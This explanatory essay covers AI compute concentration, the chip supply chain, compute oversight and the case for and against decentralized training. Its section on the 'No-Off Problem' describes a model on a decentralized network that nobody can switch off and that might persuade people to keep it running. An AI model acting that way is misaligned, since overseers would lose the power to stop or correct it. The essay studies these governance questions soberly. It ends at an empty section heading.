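# Concentrated Compute as a Point of Capture and the Case for Decentralized AI

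## What concentrated compute is and who could control it

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is usually measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in number of chips. The most capable models need so much compute that only a few companies, known as frontier labs, can train them, and those companies depend on a handful of chipmakers and data center owners. Some governments and researchers see this concentration as a means of overseeing AI, since anyone able to withhold chips can set conditions on their use. Decentralists, who want compute and models spread among many owners, expect someone to abuse this power eventually. Their opponents reply that spreading compute also spreads dangerous capabilities, or that the pooled machines of small owners are too weak to restrain the leading labs.

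### Training and inference

AI development uses data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who obtains a copy can make more copies. But compute requires chips, and a chip running one customer's job cannot run another's at the same time, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out.

During training, computers run large amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjust its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that encode what it has learned. Training a frontier model takes months on tens of thousands of specialized chips connected by fast links. Inference is running the finished model to get output. A single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and smaller models run on a laptop.

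Inference uses little compute per answer but a great deal in total. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that it already took up most AI compute worldwide. The split is more even at the labs. OpenAI, for example, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving roughly a billion users and research, including experiments and training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

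Model weights spread much more easily than the capacity to train models or serve them at scale, which is the central point of Gretzinger's essay on chip restrictions, *The Chip, Not the Code*. Weights are a file, so once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can recall it. Training its successor still takes an industrial site, and so does serving any large model to millions of people. Control over compute is therefore mostly control over who builds the next model and who can offer one at scale.

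### The supply chain

A few firms dominate almost every stage between the chip factory and the finished model. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured most of these stages on one scale. Some stages also have more recent or more specific figures. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers contract chipmaking, CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* covers cloud services, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates chip ownership and use.

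| Stage | Who leads | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Contract chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of revenue, Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% | Akimitsu |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US) | about 86% of supply | Akimitsu |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 67% of spending, Q2 2026 | CRN |
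| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71%, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Use of AI compute by frontier labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | probably under half, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

ASML's machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC buys the machines and makes chips to other companies' designs. It also does most of the packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip. TrendForce's figure covers every kind of contract chipmaking, including phone chips, so it is only a rough guide to AI chipmaking. Intel and Samsung both beat TSMC to market with the newest generation of chips, called 2-nanometer, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

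Nvidia has a large lead in designing AI chips, but it isn't the only designer. Google designs its own, and Epoch AI estimates that these chips made Google the largest single owner of AI compute at the end of 2025.

Cloud providers install the chips in data centers and rent them out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The CRN figure counts all cloud spending, so the ownership figure is the better measure for AI. It has been rising since the start of 2024, when it was 63%. The distinction between supplier and customer has also started to become less clear. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten cloud infrastructure companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026.

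Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust agencies use. It squares each participant's market share, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Chip-printing machines score 10,000, packaging 8,100, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and cloud services 1,410. Use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, and the top provider has 19%. The data on model use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. They exclude people who use a lab's own app, so the real market is probably more concentrated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts business relationships instead of market shares, also finds compute and hardware the most concentrated part of the industry, but ranks models second.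 Both studies find the greatest concentration in hardware rather than in the labs, which get most of the public attention.

A high score matters here less because suppliers could raise prices than because they could refuse to sell. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by about 1%, but if nobody will sell the input, the product can't be made. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal used in chips in tiny amounts. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, put exports under license in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. A chokepoint is a stage of supply so concentrated that whoever controls it can deny it to others.

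Computing power is even more unevenly distributed by country. The United States hosted 67% of the AI-oriented data center capacity that *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified for 2024, and announced plans would raise that share to 73% by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Yet Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, compared with 68 from American organizations. A small share of the world's chips evidently does not prevent a country from developing models, although the number of releases does not show which models were best.

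### Why compute is governable

Compute oversight means using chips and data centers to monitor, steer or stop AI development, through rules or technical measures. Sastry and colleagues list four properties of compute that make it feasible.

- **Detectable.** A large training site needs land, permits, cooling and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI's compute alone drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes.
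- **Excludable.** Users reach a chip through a network that its owner configures, and the owner can disconnect them.
- **Quantifiable.** Total operations equal the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the fraction of that speed achieved, times the running time. Take 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 990 trillion operations per second, running at 30% of peak. They need about 195 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, could have done the same work in little more than two days.
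- **Concentrated in supply.** A regulator can reach most of the world's advanced chips by dealing with very few companies.

Satellite images can show a data center but not what its chips are doing. To learn that, an overseer needs the owner's cooperation. In practice, most oversight schemes therefore involve the cloud provider, which has its own knowledge and discretion.

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. Visibility means knowing who is developing what, for example by requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers and report very large training runs. Allocation means changing who gets compute. For example, the US National AI Research Resource provides computing time to academics who could not afford it. Enforcement means stopping violations, and the proposals for it are more speculative. One is to build chips that connect at high speed to only a limited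 number of others, so that a buyer could not assemble them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. No such chips existed when Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarized the idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*.

The four properties work the same way whatever the purpose of the person using them. An official can use them to cut off a reckless developer or a political opponent. Sastry and colleagues accept this, call compute governance "a double-edged sword", and propose guardrails such as exempting small-scale computing.

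### Multi-site and decentralized training

All of this assumes that training happens in a few large places, which is becoming less true in two ways. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes them. In multi-site training, which the paper calls "distributed", one owner trains one model across several data centers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many independent owners train one model together over the internet, as contributors on different continents did with INTELLECT-1, organized by the startup Prime Intellect. Some developers want such networks to be permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol can join without an operator's approval. No training network had fully reached that goal by mid-2025.

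Both arrangements rely on synchronizing less often. Each site trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. In the standard method, the copies exchange and average their adjustments after every step, which can mean every few seconds. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about 160 seconds, so the chips would sit idle nearly all the time. In the newer methods, each copy takes many steps alone. The sites then send only the net change since their last exchange, average those changes, and continue from the shared result. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts traffic by a factor of about 500. INTELLECT-1 synchronized every 38 minutes, so a 160-second wait would add only about 7% to the running time. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the averaged model worse.

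Gretzinger argues that distributed training cannot work at the frontier because the distance between machines is a physical limit that better protocols will not remove. This claim is too strong, since labs have already trained frontier models across several data centers and newer methods reduce how much machines need to communicate. The argument is stronger for independent owners, whose models in 2025 were far smaller than those of the leading labs.

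Multi-site training does not change who controls the compute, and it helps the largest companies grow past the limits of local electricity supply. Only decentralized training adds new owners. Even so, Kryś and colleagues expect the big cloud companies to keep their lead, because these companies can adopt any improvement the decentralized projects discover and will still have more chips.

### Three forms of capture

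An oversight power is captured when it is used for the ends of those who hold or influence it instead of its original purpose. Strict or unpopular use is not capture. For example, suppose a legislature lets officials deny chips to foreign weapons programs. Officials who do so are using the power as intended, but they have captured it if they use it to punish a company for criticizing the government.

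**Capture by a government.** A government can exploit concentrated compute if it has legal authority over a chokepoint. The United States has that authority over most data centers and chip design, the Netherlands over chip-printing machines, and China over gallium. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose work Akimitsu draws on, say a state can use a chokepoint to deny others access or to watch what passes through. This puts at risk foreign countries that depend on imported chips or rented computing, domestic companies that fall out of favor, and ordinary users whose service could stop or whose activity officials could see. Sastry and colleagues add the historical risk that centralized power suppresses dissent and entrenches existing inequalities.

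**Capture by a private supplier.** A chipmaker or cloud provider has power over others because it has the compute they need. Regulation can increase that power, for instance by asking providers to screen customers. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warns that large technology companies can use their control of computing infrastructure, among other assets, to "pick winners and losers" in the AI market. Google has a clear conflict of interest because it rents compute to Anthropic while running a competing lab, Google DeepMind. A supplier might also act from political motives, though Sastry and colleagues saw little sign of that in early 2024. This kind of capture harms labs that rent compute, their customers, and outside researchers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) emphasizes the harm to researchers, noting that universities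 without large-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their own systems, and that renting it can leave them dependent on the firms they are trying to evaluate.

**Capture by incumbents who shape the rules.** A regulator formally has the power, but established companies influence how it is used. Suppose a law requires a license for very large training runs. A frontier lab can afford the lawyers and audits and wait out the delay, while a new competitor may not be able to, so the lab has reason to support the rule whether or not it improves safety. Drawing on the economist Luigi Zingales, Akimitsu argues that market power gives companies both the money and the motive to lobby. Capture hurts would-be competitors, leaves customers with fewer choices, and gives the public less protection than the law promised. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that several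 co-authors of the paper by Sastry and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and they call suspicion about this "healthy". It is hard to tell whether the suspicion is justified, because an honest regulator worried about dangerous models might write the same license requirement.

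## The case for decentralized AI as a check on power

The best-known version of the decentralist argument comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who first set it out in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, developed it after a year of criticism. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration: speeding up technologies that protect people and distribute power, ahead of those that help people attack or dominate others. Most other versions come from people who are building decentralized AI networks. No single author lists all the steps, but together they make this argument:

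1. Whoever controls frontier AI has great power over other people.
2. A few companies and governments control the compute that frontier AI needs.
3. Whoever holds a power created for safety can use it for other ends.
4. Promises and laws restrain the holder only while the holder consents.
5. No single order can withdraw compute that belongs to many owners.
6. Decentralized compute is therefore a structural check, meaning one that works whatever the intentions of those in power.

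### AI, compute and power

Buterin's 2023 essay argues that the need for other people's cooperation has limited rulers in the past. A distant official could ignore an order, and a soldier could refuse to shoot. AI could remove both limits, because software can interpret everything that surveillance collects and robots can replace soldiers who might refuse orders. OpenAI was then serving more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees. Buterin feared that a political elite of about 500 people could use similar tools to control a whole country.

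Whoever controls AI could also influence what people believe. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, gives the example of AI tutors. A student who asks whether oligopolies are bad will get different answers from different teachers and books. If most schools used tutors built on the same few models, the owners of those models would influence the answers a generation of students got. Supporters of compute oversight generally agree that AI confers power, which is why they want oversight.

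The supply chain figures show that compute is concentrated, and decentralists give reasons to expect this to last. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a startup that builds networks for decentralized training, extrapolates the trend in training compute to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. One such run would need roughly 20 million H100 chips, about 12 times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and only a handful of companies could afford that. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) draw the political conclusion: "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier."

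Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, a translated reprint of an essay on the balance of power, explains how economies of scale can widen an organization's lead. An organization with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice the progress, so its lead might grow from 2 times to 2.02 times in a year and keep widening. This used to be slowed by the inefficiency of large organizations and by rivals, who could copy them by hiring their staff or taking their products apart. Automation now makes large organizations easier to run, and customers can use proprietary software without being able to inspect or change it. One example is a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

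### Why decentralists distrust the holder

Buterin argues against central control because "the center is often itself the source of risk." His main example is Covid. Governments funded research that may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus remains unproven, and the slow acknowledgment was a mistake rather than an abuse of power. These cases are evidence that central bodies can fail, but not of capture.

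Buterin's point about militaries is stronger. He considers them the most likely cause of a disaster involving superintelligent AI, yet expects governments to exempt their own militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from any safety rules. The rules would then fail to restrain the actors he fears most. Liberman and Liberman (2026), in *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI*, point to powers already in use. US export controls restrict which countries can develop certain AI capabilities, and AI providers have limited what developers can do under safety policies that no independent body can audit. Liberman and Liberman do not name the providers, so readers cannot check whether safety was a pretext. Supporters of compute oversight such as Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge this risk but prefer a different remedy.

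Companies can break their promises to use power well. Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "good intentions are not a governance system." Long notes, for example, that OpenAI dropped its commitment not to allow military use of its models. Formal checks can also fail. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the authority to restrain the company, but when its members tried to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, they would not explain their reasons in detail, and the staff threatened to quit. Buterin thinks the episode discredited plans that give a small group great power and hope the group will use it well. He also ran nine social media polls asking whether people would prefer one body to monopolize advanced AI or a ten-year delay for everyone. A majority chose delay every time, whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an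 international body, though the polls were small and his followers do not represent the public well.

The claim that restraint depends on consent is convincing for promises but too strong for laws. A court can compel a company to act against its will, and a legislature can take back a power it granted. Decentralists would do better to argue that legal remedies are slow. A startup that loses its compute may be bankrupt before a judge hears its case, even if it would have won. Where a government controls the courts, the law offers no protection against it.

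### Compute that no single order can withdraw

A single order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. Advocates of decentralized AI want systems that nobody could shut down this way. Jake Brukhman, founder of the investment firm CoinFund, makes the case in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026). He argues that a worldwide network of millions of laptops, phones and servers cannot be "outspent, sanctioned, or seized" as a data center can.

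Such a network survives through redundancy. Suppose a model consists of 100 pieces, each stored on 10 machines, and half of all machines disappear at random. The chance of losing all 10 copies of a given piece is 1 in 1,024. The whole model survives with probability (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or about 91%. With 20 copies of each piece, the probability rises to 99.99%.

A government order, however, might remove every machine in one country, or every owner who relies on one payment service, rather than machines at random. If those machines held all the copies of even one piece of the model, the model would stop working. A network with a thousand owners in ten countries could therefore be safer than one with a million owners in a single country. Decentralized owners also depend on the same few chip suppliers as everyone else. A government could leave a network's existing machines alone but block it from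 getting new ones, and the network would fall further behind with each generation of chips.

### How strong the check would be

Many separate owners can check concentrated power only if their combined compute is useful enough to matter. Unpaid volunteers have not come close to that. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked in 2020 at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) by Long's count. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 could reach about 350 exaFLOPS.

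Long and Gensyn therefore want to pay contributors, as Bitcoin does. Bitcoin's protocol rewards people for running machines that secure its ledger, and those machines drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. Meta's chips would draw about 0.24 gigawatts, roughly a seventieth as much. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, but not that such a network could train a model, because Bitcoin's calculations are different and its machines need to exchange very little data. The gap is also smaller in a more recent comparison, with Bitcoin drawing about nine times as much power as OpenAI did at the end of 2025.

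Brukhman expects AI to move to smaller machines, as computing did. IBM once assumed that serious computing needed a central mainframe, and then the personal computer arrived. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that AI is moving in the opposite direction, because computers got smaller after the 1970s while AI systems are getting bigger, as more compute makes them more capable. On present trends, this account fits frontier models better than Brukhman's does. Brukhman's partial answer is that researchers in fields such as biology and materials science want specialized models, which take far less compute to train.

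The Liberman brothers, who created Gonka, a decentralized network for inference, argue that the network does not have to outperform the largest cloud companies as long as it makes them "optional." Customers who can leave are harder to exploit, because even a somewhat worse alternative limits the damage if a provider doubles its price or changes its terms.

Decentralized compute can protect people from losing access to AI more easily than it can protect them from AI that others control. It helps a company whose provider cuts it off, but it does much less for citizens under AI surveillance, because the government watching them still has its own data centers. Yet surveillance and robot armies are what made control over AI so alarming in the first place.

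Buterin recognizes the problem and criticizes other supporters of decentralized AI for neglecting it. If attacking is easier than defending, spreading capabilities creates a constant risk of catastrophe and an opening for a ruler who offers protection and never gives up power. Buterin therefore wants investment in defenses that work without a central authority, such as secure software, better indoor air, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from public instructions.

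Buterin also doubts that many competing AIs would stay in balance by themselves. When one program ran more than 70% of an important part of Ethereum, its share fell below 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. A self-improving AI might pull ahead too fast for anyone to respond. He therefore sees spreading compute as only part of an effective check.

### The No-Off Problem

A network that nobody can shut down is also dangerous if it runs a harmful model. Long, who works at Pluralis Research and supports such networks, gives the clearest account of this risk.

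Long's proposal, Protocol Learning, would let contributors own the model they train. Each would receive a share proportional to the compute they supplied, which they could use to run the model or sell access to others. Each machine would hold only part of the model. Long aims to make assembling a complete copy at least as expensive as training a new model from scratch. Otherwise someone could copy the finished model, run it more cheaply in a data center and leave the contributors with nothing to sell. In 2024, no system had all the technical properties the plan requires.

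The people who run a data center can turn off its power, but a model on Long's network would keep running as long as enough machines remained to hold all its pieces. To stop it, participants would have to withdraw within a short time of one another, and each would lose income by doing so. Newcomers would have a financial reason to replace them, and a sufficiently persuasive model might recruit them. Long calls this the No-Off Problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning.

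Long does not claim to have solved this problem. His main reply is that decentralization reduces other risks by more than it raises this one. The training data and methods would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden flaws. Nobody would hold the full weights, so nobody could strip out the safeguards without other participants' agreement. People who owned a model together would also have less reason to race one another. Long goes too far in saying that openness would entirely remove the risk of hidden dangerous behavior, since a model can learn things that nobody would predict from reading its training data. None of these benefits would help anyone stop a dangerous model once it was running.

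Long does suggest one emergency measure, sabotaging the training run. Whether that is feasible depends on how the network checks its contributors' work. One method is to require a deposit from each contributor, recheck a small sample of the work, and destroy the deposit of anyone whose work is found to be wrong. Suppose a piece of work costs $1 to do honestly and pays $1.10, the network checks 2% of the work, and the deposit is $100. An honest contributor earns 10 cents. Someone who submits junk collects $1.10 in 98% of cases and loses $100 in the other 2%, for an average loss of about 92 cents. Submitting junk is therefore unprofitable, but a government that wanted to ruin the model could decide to accept the loss.

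Sabotage would work only during training, since a finished model no longer depends on contributors' updates. It would also stop working if checking those updates took few resources and became nearly perfect, in which case Long says physical disruption of communications might be the only option left. Anyone with enough money could sabotage a network. A government could do so to stop a dangerous model or one that helps its critics, so making a network easier to stop in an emergency also makes it less able to protect people from those who would abuse that power.

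Under shared ownership, participants who contribute more compute get a larger share of the model. Large data centers may join, so the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute could come to own most of a model too. Long acknowledges that participants with more compute would have more influence, but expects power to be less concentrated than it is now.

### Four reasons to decentralize

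Advocates of decentralized AI have at least four different aims, though they often speak as if they all wanted the same thing. Some of their remedies conflict.

| Aim | Whose power it would limit | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty from the state | People's own government | Privacy tools and networks that no state can shut down |
| Competition among firms | Leading labs and cloud companies | Open protocols and shared technology |
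| National sovereignty | Foreign governments and suppliers | Domestic compute, or part ownership of shared models |
| Safety through plurality | Any single dominant company, state or AI | Many comparable AI systems and stronger defenses |

People who want sovereignty and people who want liberty disagree about national computing centers. Liberman and Liberman estimate that the United States controls about 75% of high-performance AI compute and China about 15%, leaving 191 other countries to share the rest. They give no source, and their figure for China is well above Epoch AI's estimate of chip ownership. If one of those 191 countries built its own data centers, it would depend less on foreigners, but its citizens would depend more on their government. Long suggests that smaller countries contribute compute to shared models and become part owners. That would avoid a national monopoly, but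 no country could decide alone how a shared model behaves.

Promoting competition can require a stronger state. Buterin wants governments to force the spread of technology, and cites the EU's common charging port requirement and US restrictions on agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests a tax on proprietary technology that would fall to zero for companies that share theirs. Such measures weaken dominant companies by giving officials more control over them. Someone who mainly fears the government would prefer another of Buterin's proposals, adversarial interoperability, which means building products that connect to a dominant company's service without its permission.

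Supporters of decentralization disagree most sharply over whether anyone should be able to stop AI in an emergency. Those concerned with liberty want a network that no government can shut down, while those concerned with safety may also want a way to halt AI. Buterin, the most prominent decentralist, would start with legal liability for those who use, offer or develop AI, and perhaps for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, although he admits that this would not restrain militaries. He would support a form of compute oversight only if liability proved too weak. It would allow the world's available compute to be cut by 90 to 99% for one or two years, for instance through industrial chips that need regular international approval to keep running.

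### Who stands to gain

Many of the people making this argument would profit if others accepted it. Brukhman's fund invests in decentralized AI companies. Gensyn is such a company, and Long works for another. Toth and Oprisa work at Spheroid Labs, which is developing its own training protocol, and the Liberman brothers created Gonka. Their opponents have interests too, since leading labs could benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

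Brukhman's financial stake does not affect whether his argument is valid, or whether compute is concentrated and its holders can abuse that position. His stake matters more where readers have to rely on his judgment, especially in his forecasts. He writes that every major objection to decentralized training has been overcome, including the objection about scale, yet he agrees with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that it remains behind the frontier. Gensyn has a similar interest but was more cautious. Its essay acknowledged that decentralized methods had mostly reached only 1 to 2 billion parameters at the time, and that going much further would take new breakthroughs or different kinds of models.

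## The case for keeping large-scale compute under oversight

Supporters of compute oversight start from the problem that Long left unsolved. If an AI system could do severe, irreversible harm, punishing its developer afterward would not help, so someone has to be able to see the danger and stop the system in time. They argue that, of the things a developer needs, only compute gives outsiders a practical way to do this. They also expect compute to stay in few hands whether or not governments regulate it, so they see public authority over large training runs as protection against the labs as well as against dangerous models.

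### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument for prevention in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than careful policy, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

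His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If the easier method worked, governments could not keep it secret for long, since other physicists would rediscover it, and they could not rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city without cooperating.

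Under the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

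- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual."

He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

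Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people whom the threat of punishment would not deter from devastating civilization. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. They pose little danger until mass destruction becomes easy enough for anyone to carry out. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, so that each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely. Then 8,000 attackers cover about 3.9 of these ranges and 4,000 cover about 3.6, so persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce the risk by only about 8%. Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10%. Well-meaning people can add to the danger through the unilateralist's curse, which means that a harmful act becomes more likely as more people are able to perform it alone.

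Bostrom concludes that only prevention offers general protection. States would need to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and some form of global governance would have to deal with states that refused. Waiting for a clear warning might be fatal, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a blogger could explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of its powers unused.

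Even without widespread access, a few powerful actors could devastate civilization if they had strong enough incentives, as two nuclear powers might if whichever struck first would survive. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could create such incentives, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless rival. Limiting AI to a few actors would not reduce this danger unless someone could also restrain them.

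The hypothesis is about technology in general and does not establish that AI is a black ball, but one of Bostrom's more modest proposals closely resembles compute oversight. He suggests that a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, rather than anyone being able to buy a machine that makes DNA. Cloud companies could play the same role for AI, and monitoring them would be far less intrusive than monitoring everyone.

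### Bostrom's warning and his critics

Bostrom describes full surveillance in deliberately Orwellian terms, as a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and "freedom officers" respond to anything suspicious. He warns that such a system could help despots survive rebellions, and that even an unused one would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism." A world government captured by a harmful ideology or special interest might also never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

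Bostrom does not say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers, but he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project that a frightened government would rush to build in a crisis. He also thinks safeguards could make abuse harder, such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are less hopeful. They think Bostrom accepts the logic of security uncritically. Whoever decides what endangers humanity can pass off their own interests as everyone's, and they fear this power would go to a "global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy. They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk can be distant and uncertain, so a power that exists to prevent risks can keep expanding. This objection applies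 to compute because almost any large training run poses some risk. Officials would have a more limited power if they could stop only runs that pose a demonstrated threat. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against existential danger do more harm than good.

Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* suggests that oppressive surveillance could create the people it is supposed to stop, which would then lead to more surveillance. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism similarly radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization if they could. A novel is weak evidence for this, and inspecting data centers would not oppress most people. It is more useful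 here that Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and locating the dangerous ones in advance, so that governments could restrict those and leave the rest alone. Ćirković also defends Bostrom against the charge of promoting totalitarianism, because Bostrom ties the severity of his measures to the size of the threat.

Being able to halt a training run would offer little protection against some dangers. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, for example, that growing complexity can make a society fragile enough to collapse even without a single catastrophic invention.

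Decentralists can accept much of Bostrom's argument and still reject his remedy. Buterin would instead speed up protective technology, which Bostrom also supports under the name "differential technological development." Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that neither of them solves the problem of making protective technology profitable, and that markets undersupply safety because everyone benefits from it whether they pay or not. Bostrom thinks better defenses can gain time but are not enough where destruction is permanently easier than protection.

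The decentralists' stronger reply is that tyranny can also be irreversible. Bostrom says the capture of a world government could be "game over for political progress." If so, the risk of permanent harm is a reason to oppose a central power as well as a reason to create one.

### Why supporters focus on training runs

Few people who want to destroy civilization could afford to train a frontier model, so they would more likely use one that somebody else had trained. Compute oversight would therefore mostly restrict companies with no destructive intentions, to keep dangerous capabilities from being developed or reaching the public. Supporters focus on training because anyone can copy a finished model, while a large training run needs equipment that outsiders can find, measure and switch off.

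Besides reporting rules, Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of who owns which chips. They also discuss having several parties share control of a risky training run, so that it could go ahead only with their approval. The paper's many contributors disagree about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

Overseeing compute also gives authorities a second chance to intervene, after a model has been trained. Kryś and colleagues point out that an authority could act against a data center running thousands of copies of a model even when the weights are public. If those copies ran on a peer-to-peer network with no organization in charge, the authority might have nobody to approach.

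Decentralists can answer that this form of control misses important dangers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a specialized model might be dangerous even if it took little compute to train, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability. A regulator could respond by covering smaller training runs, which would bring more people under its power. Buterin's objection about military exemptions also applies.

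There is still a case for overseeing the largest runs despite both objections. New capabilities usually appear in them first, so overseers might gain time to prepare before models trained with less compute catch up. But the objections weaken the claim that compute oversight could provide the general protection Bostrom has in mind.

### Whether compute would spread without regulation

Supporters of oversight say economies of scale would concentrate compute even if governments did nothing. Experts quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* predict that frontier training runs will need data centers drawing five gigawatts by 2030, enough to power New York City. A company can spread that demand over several sites, but it still has to pay for all of them. Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies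 own enough data center capacity to train frontier models, even counting all of each company's sites together.

Decentralized projects have far less money than large technology companies. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. According to Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. That is about 70 times as much, and it doesn't include spending on chips.

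If this is right, abolishing public oversight would leave the same companies in charge of frontier AI and remove one of the few outside limits on them. The labs would then answer mainly to their investors and managers. Supporters of oversight therefore regard a public power to inspect a lab or halt its work as a check on private power. It might also be more reliable than a company's internal checks, because a regulator does not need the support of the lab's staff, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

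Decentralists have a good answer to part of this. Even if economies of scale guarantee some concentration, rules can increase it. A market with twelve developers gives customers and governments more alternatives than one with three, so a license expensive enough to eliminate nine of them would do harm. Governments and labs may also work together instead of restraining each other, especially when a government wants a lab's models for its military. Transformer's researchers find it reassuring that an overseer would have so few companies to watch, but a government that wanted to misuse AI would also have only a few companies to pressure.

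Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, might make decentralized training easier because it needs less communication between chips than earlier stages of training. However, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer that its effects are still poorly understood.

### AI agents that exceeded their instructions

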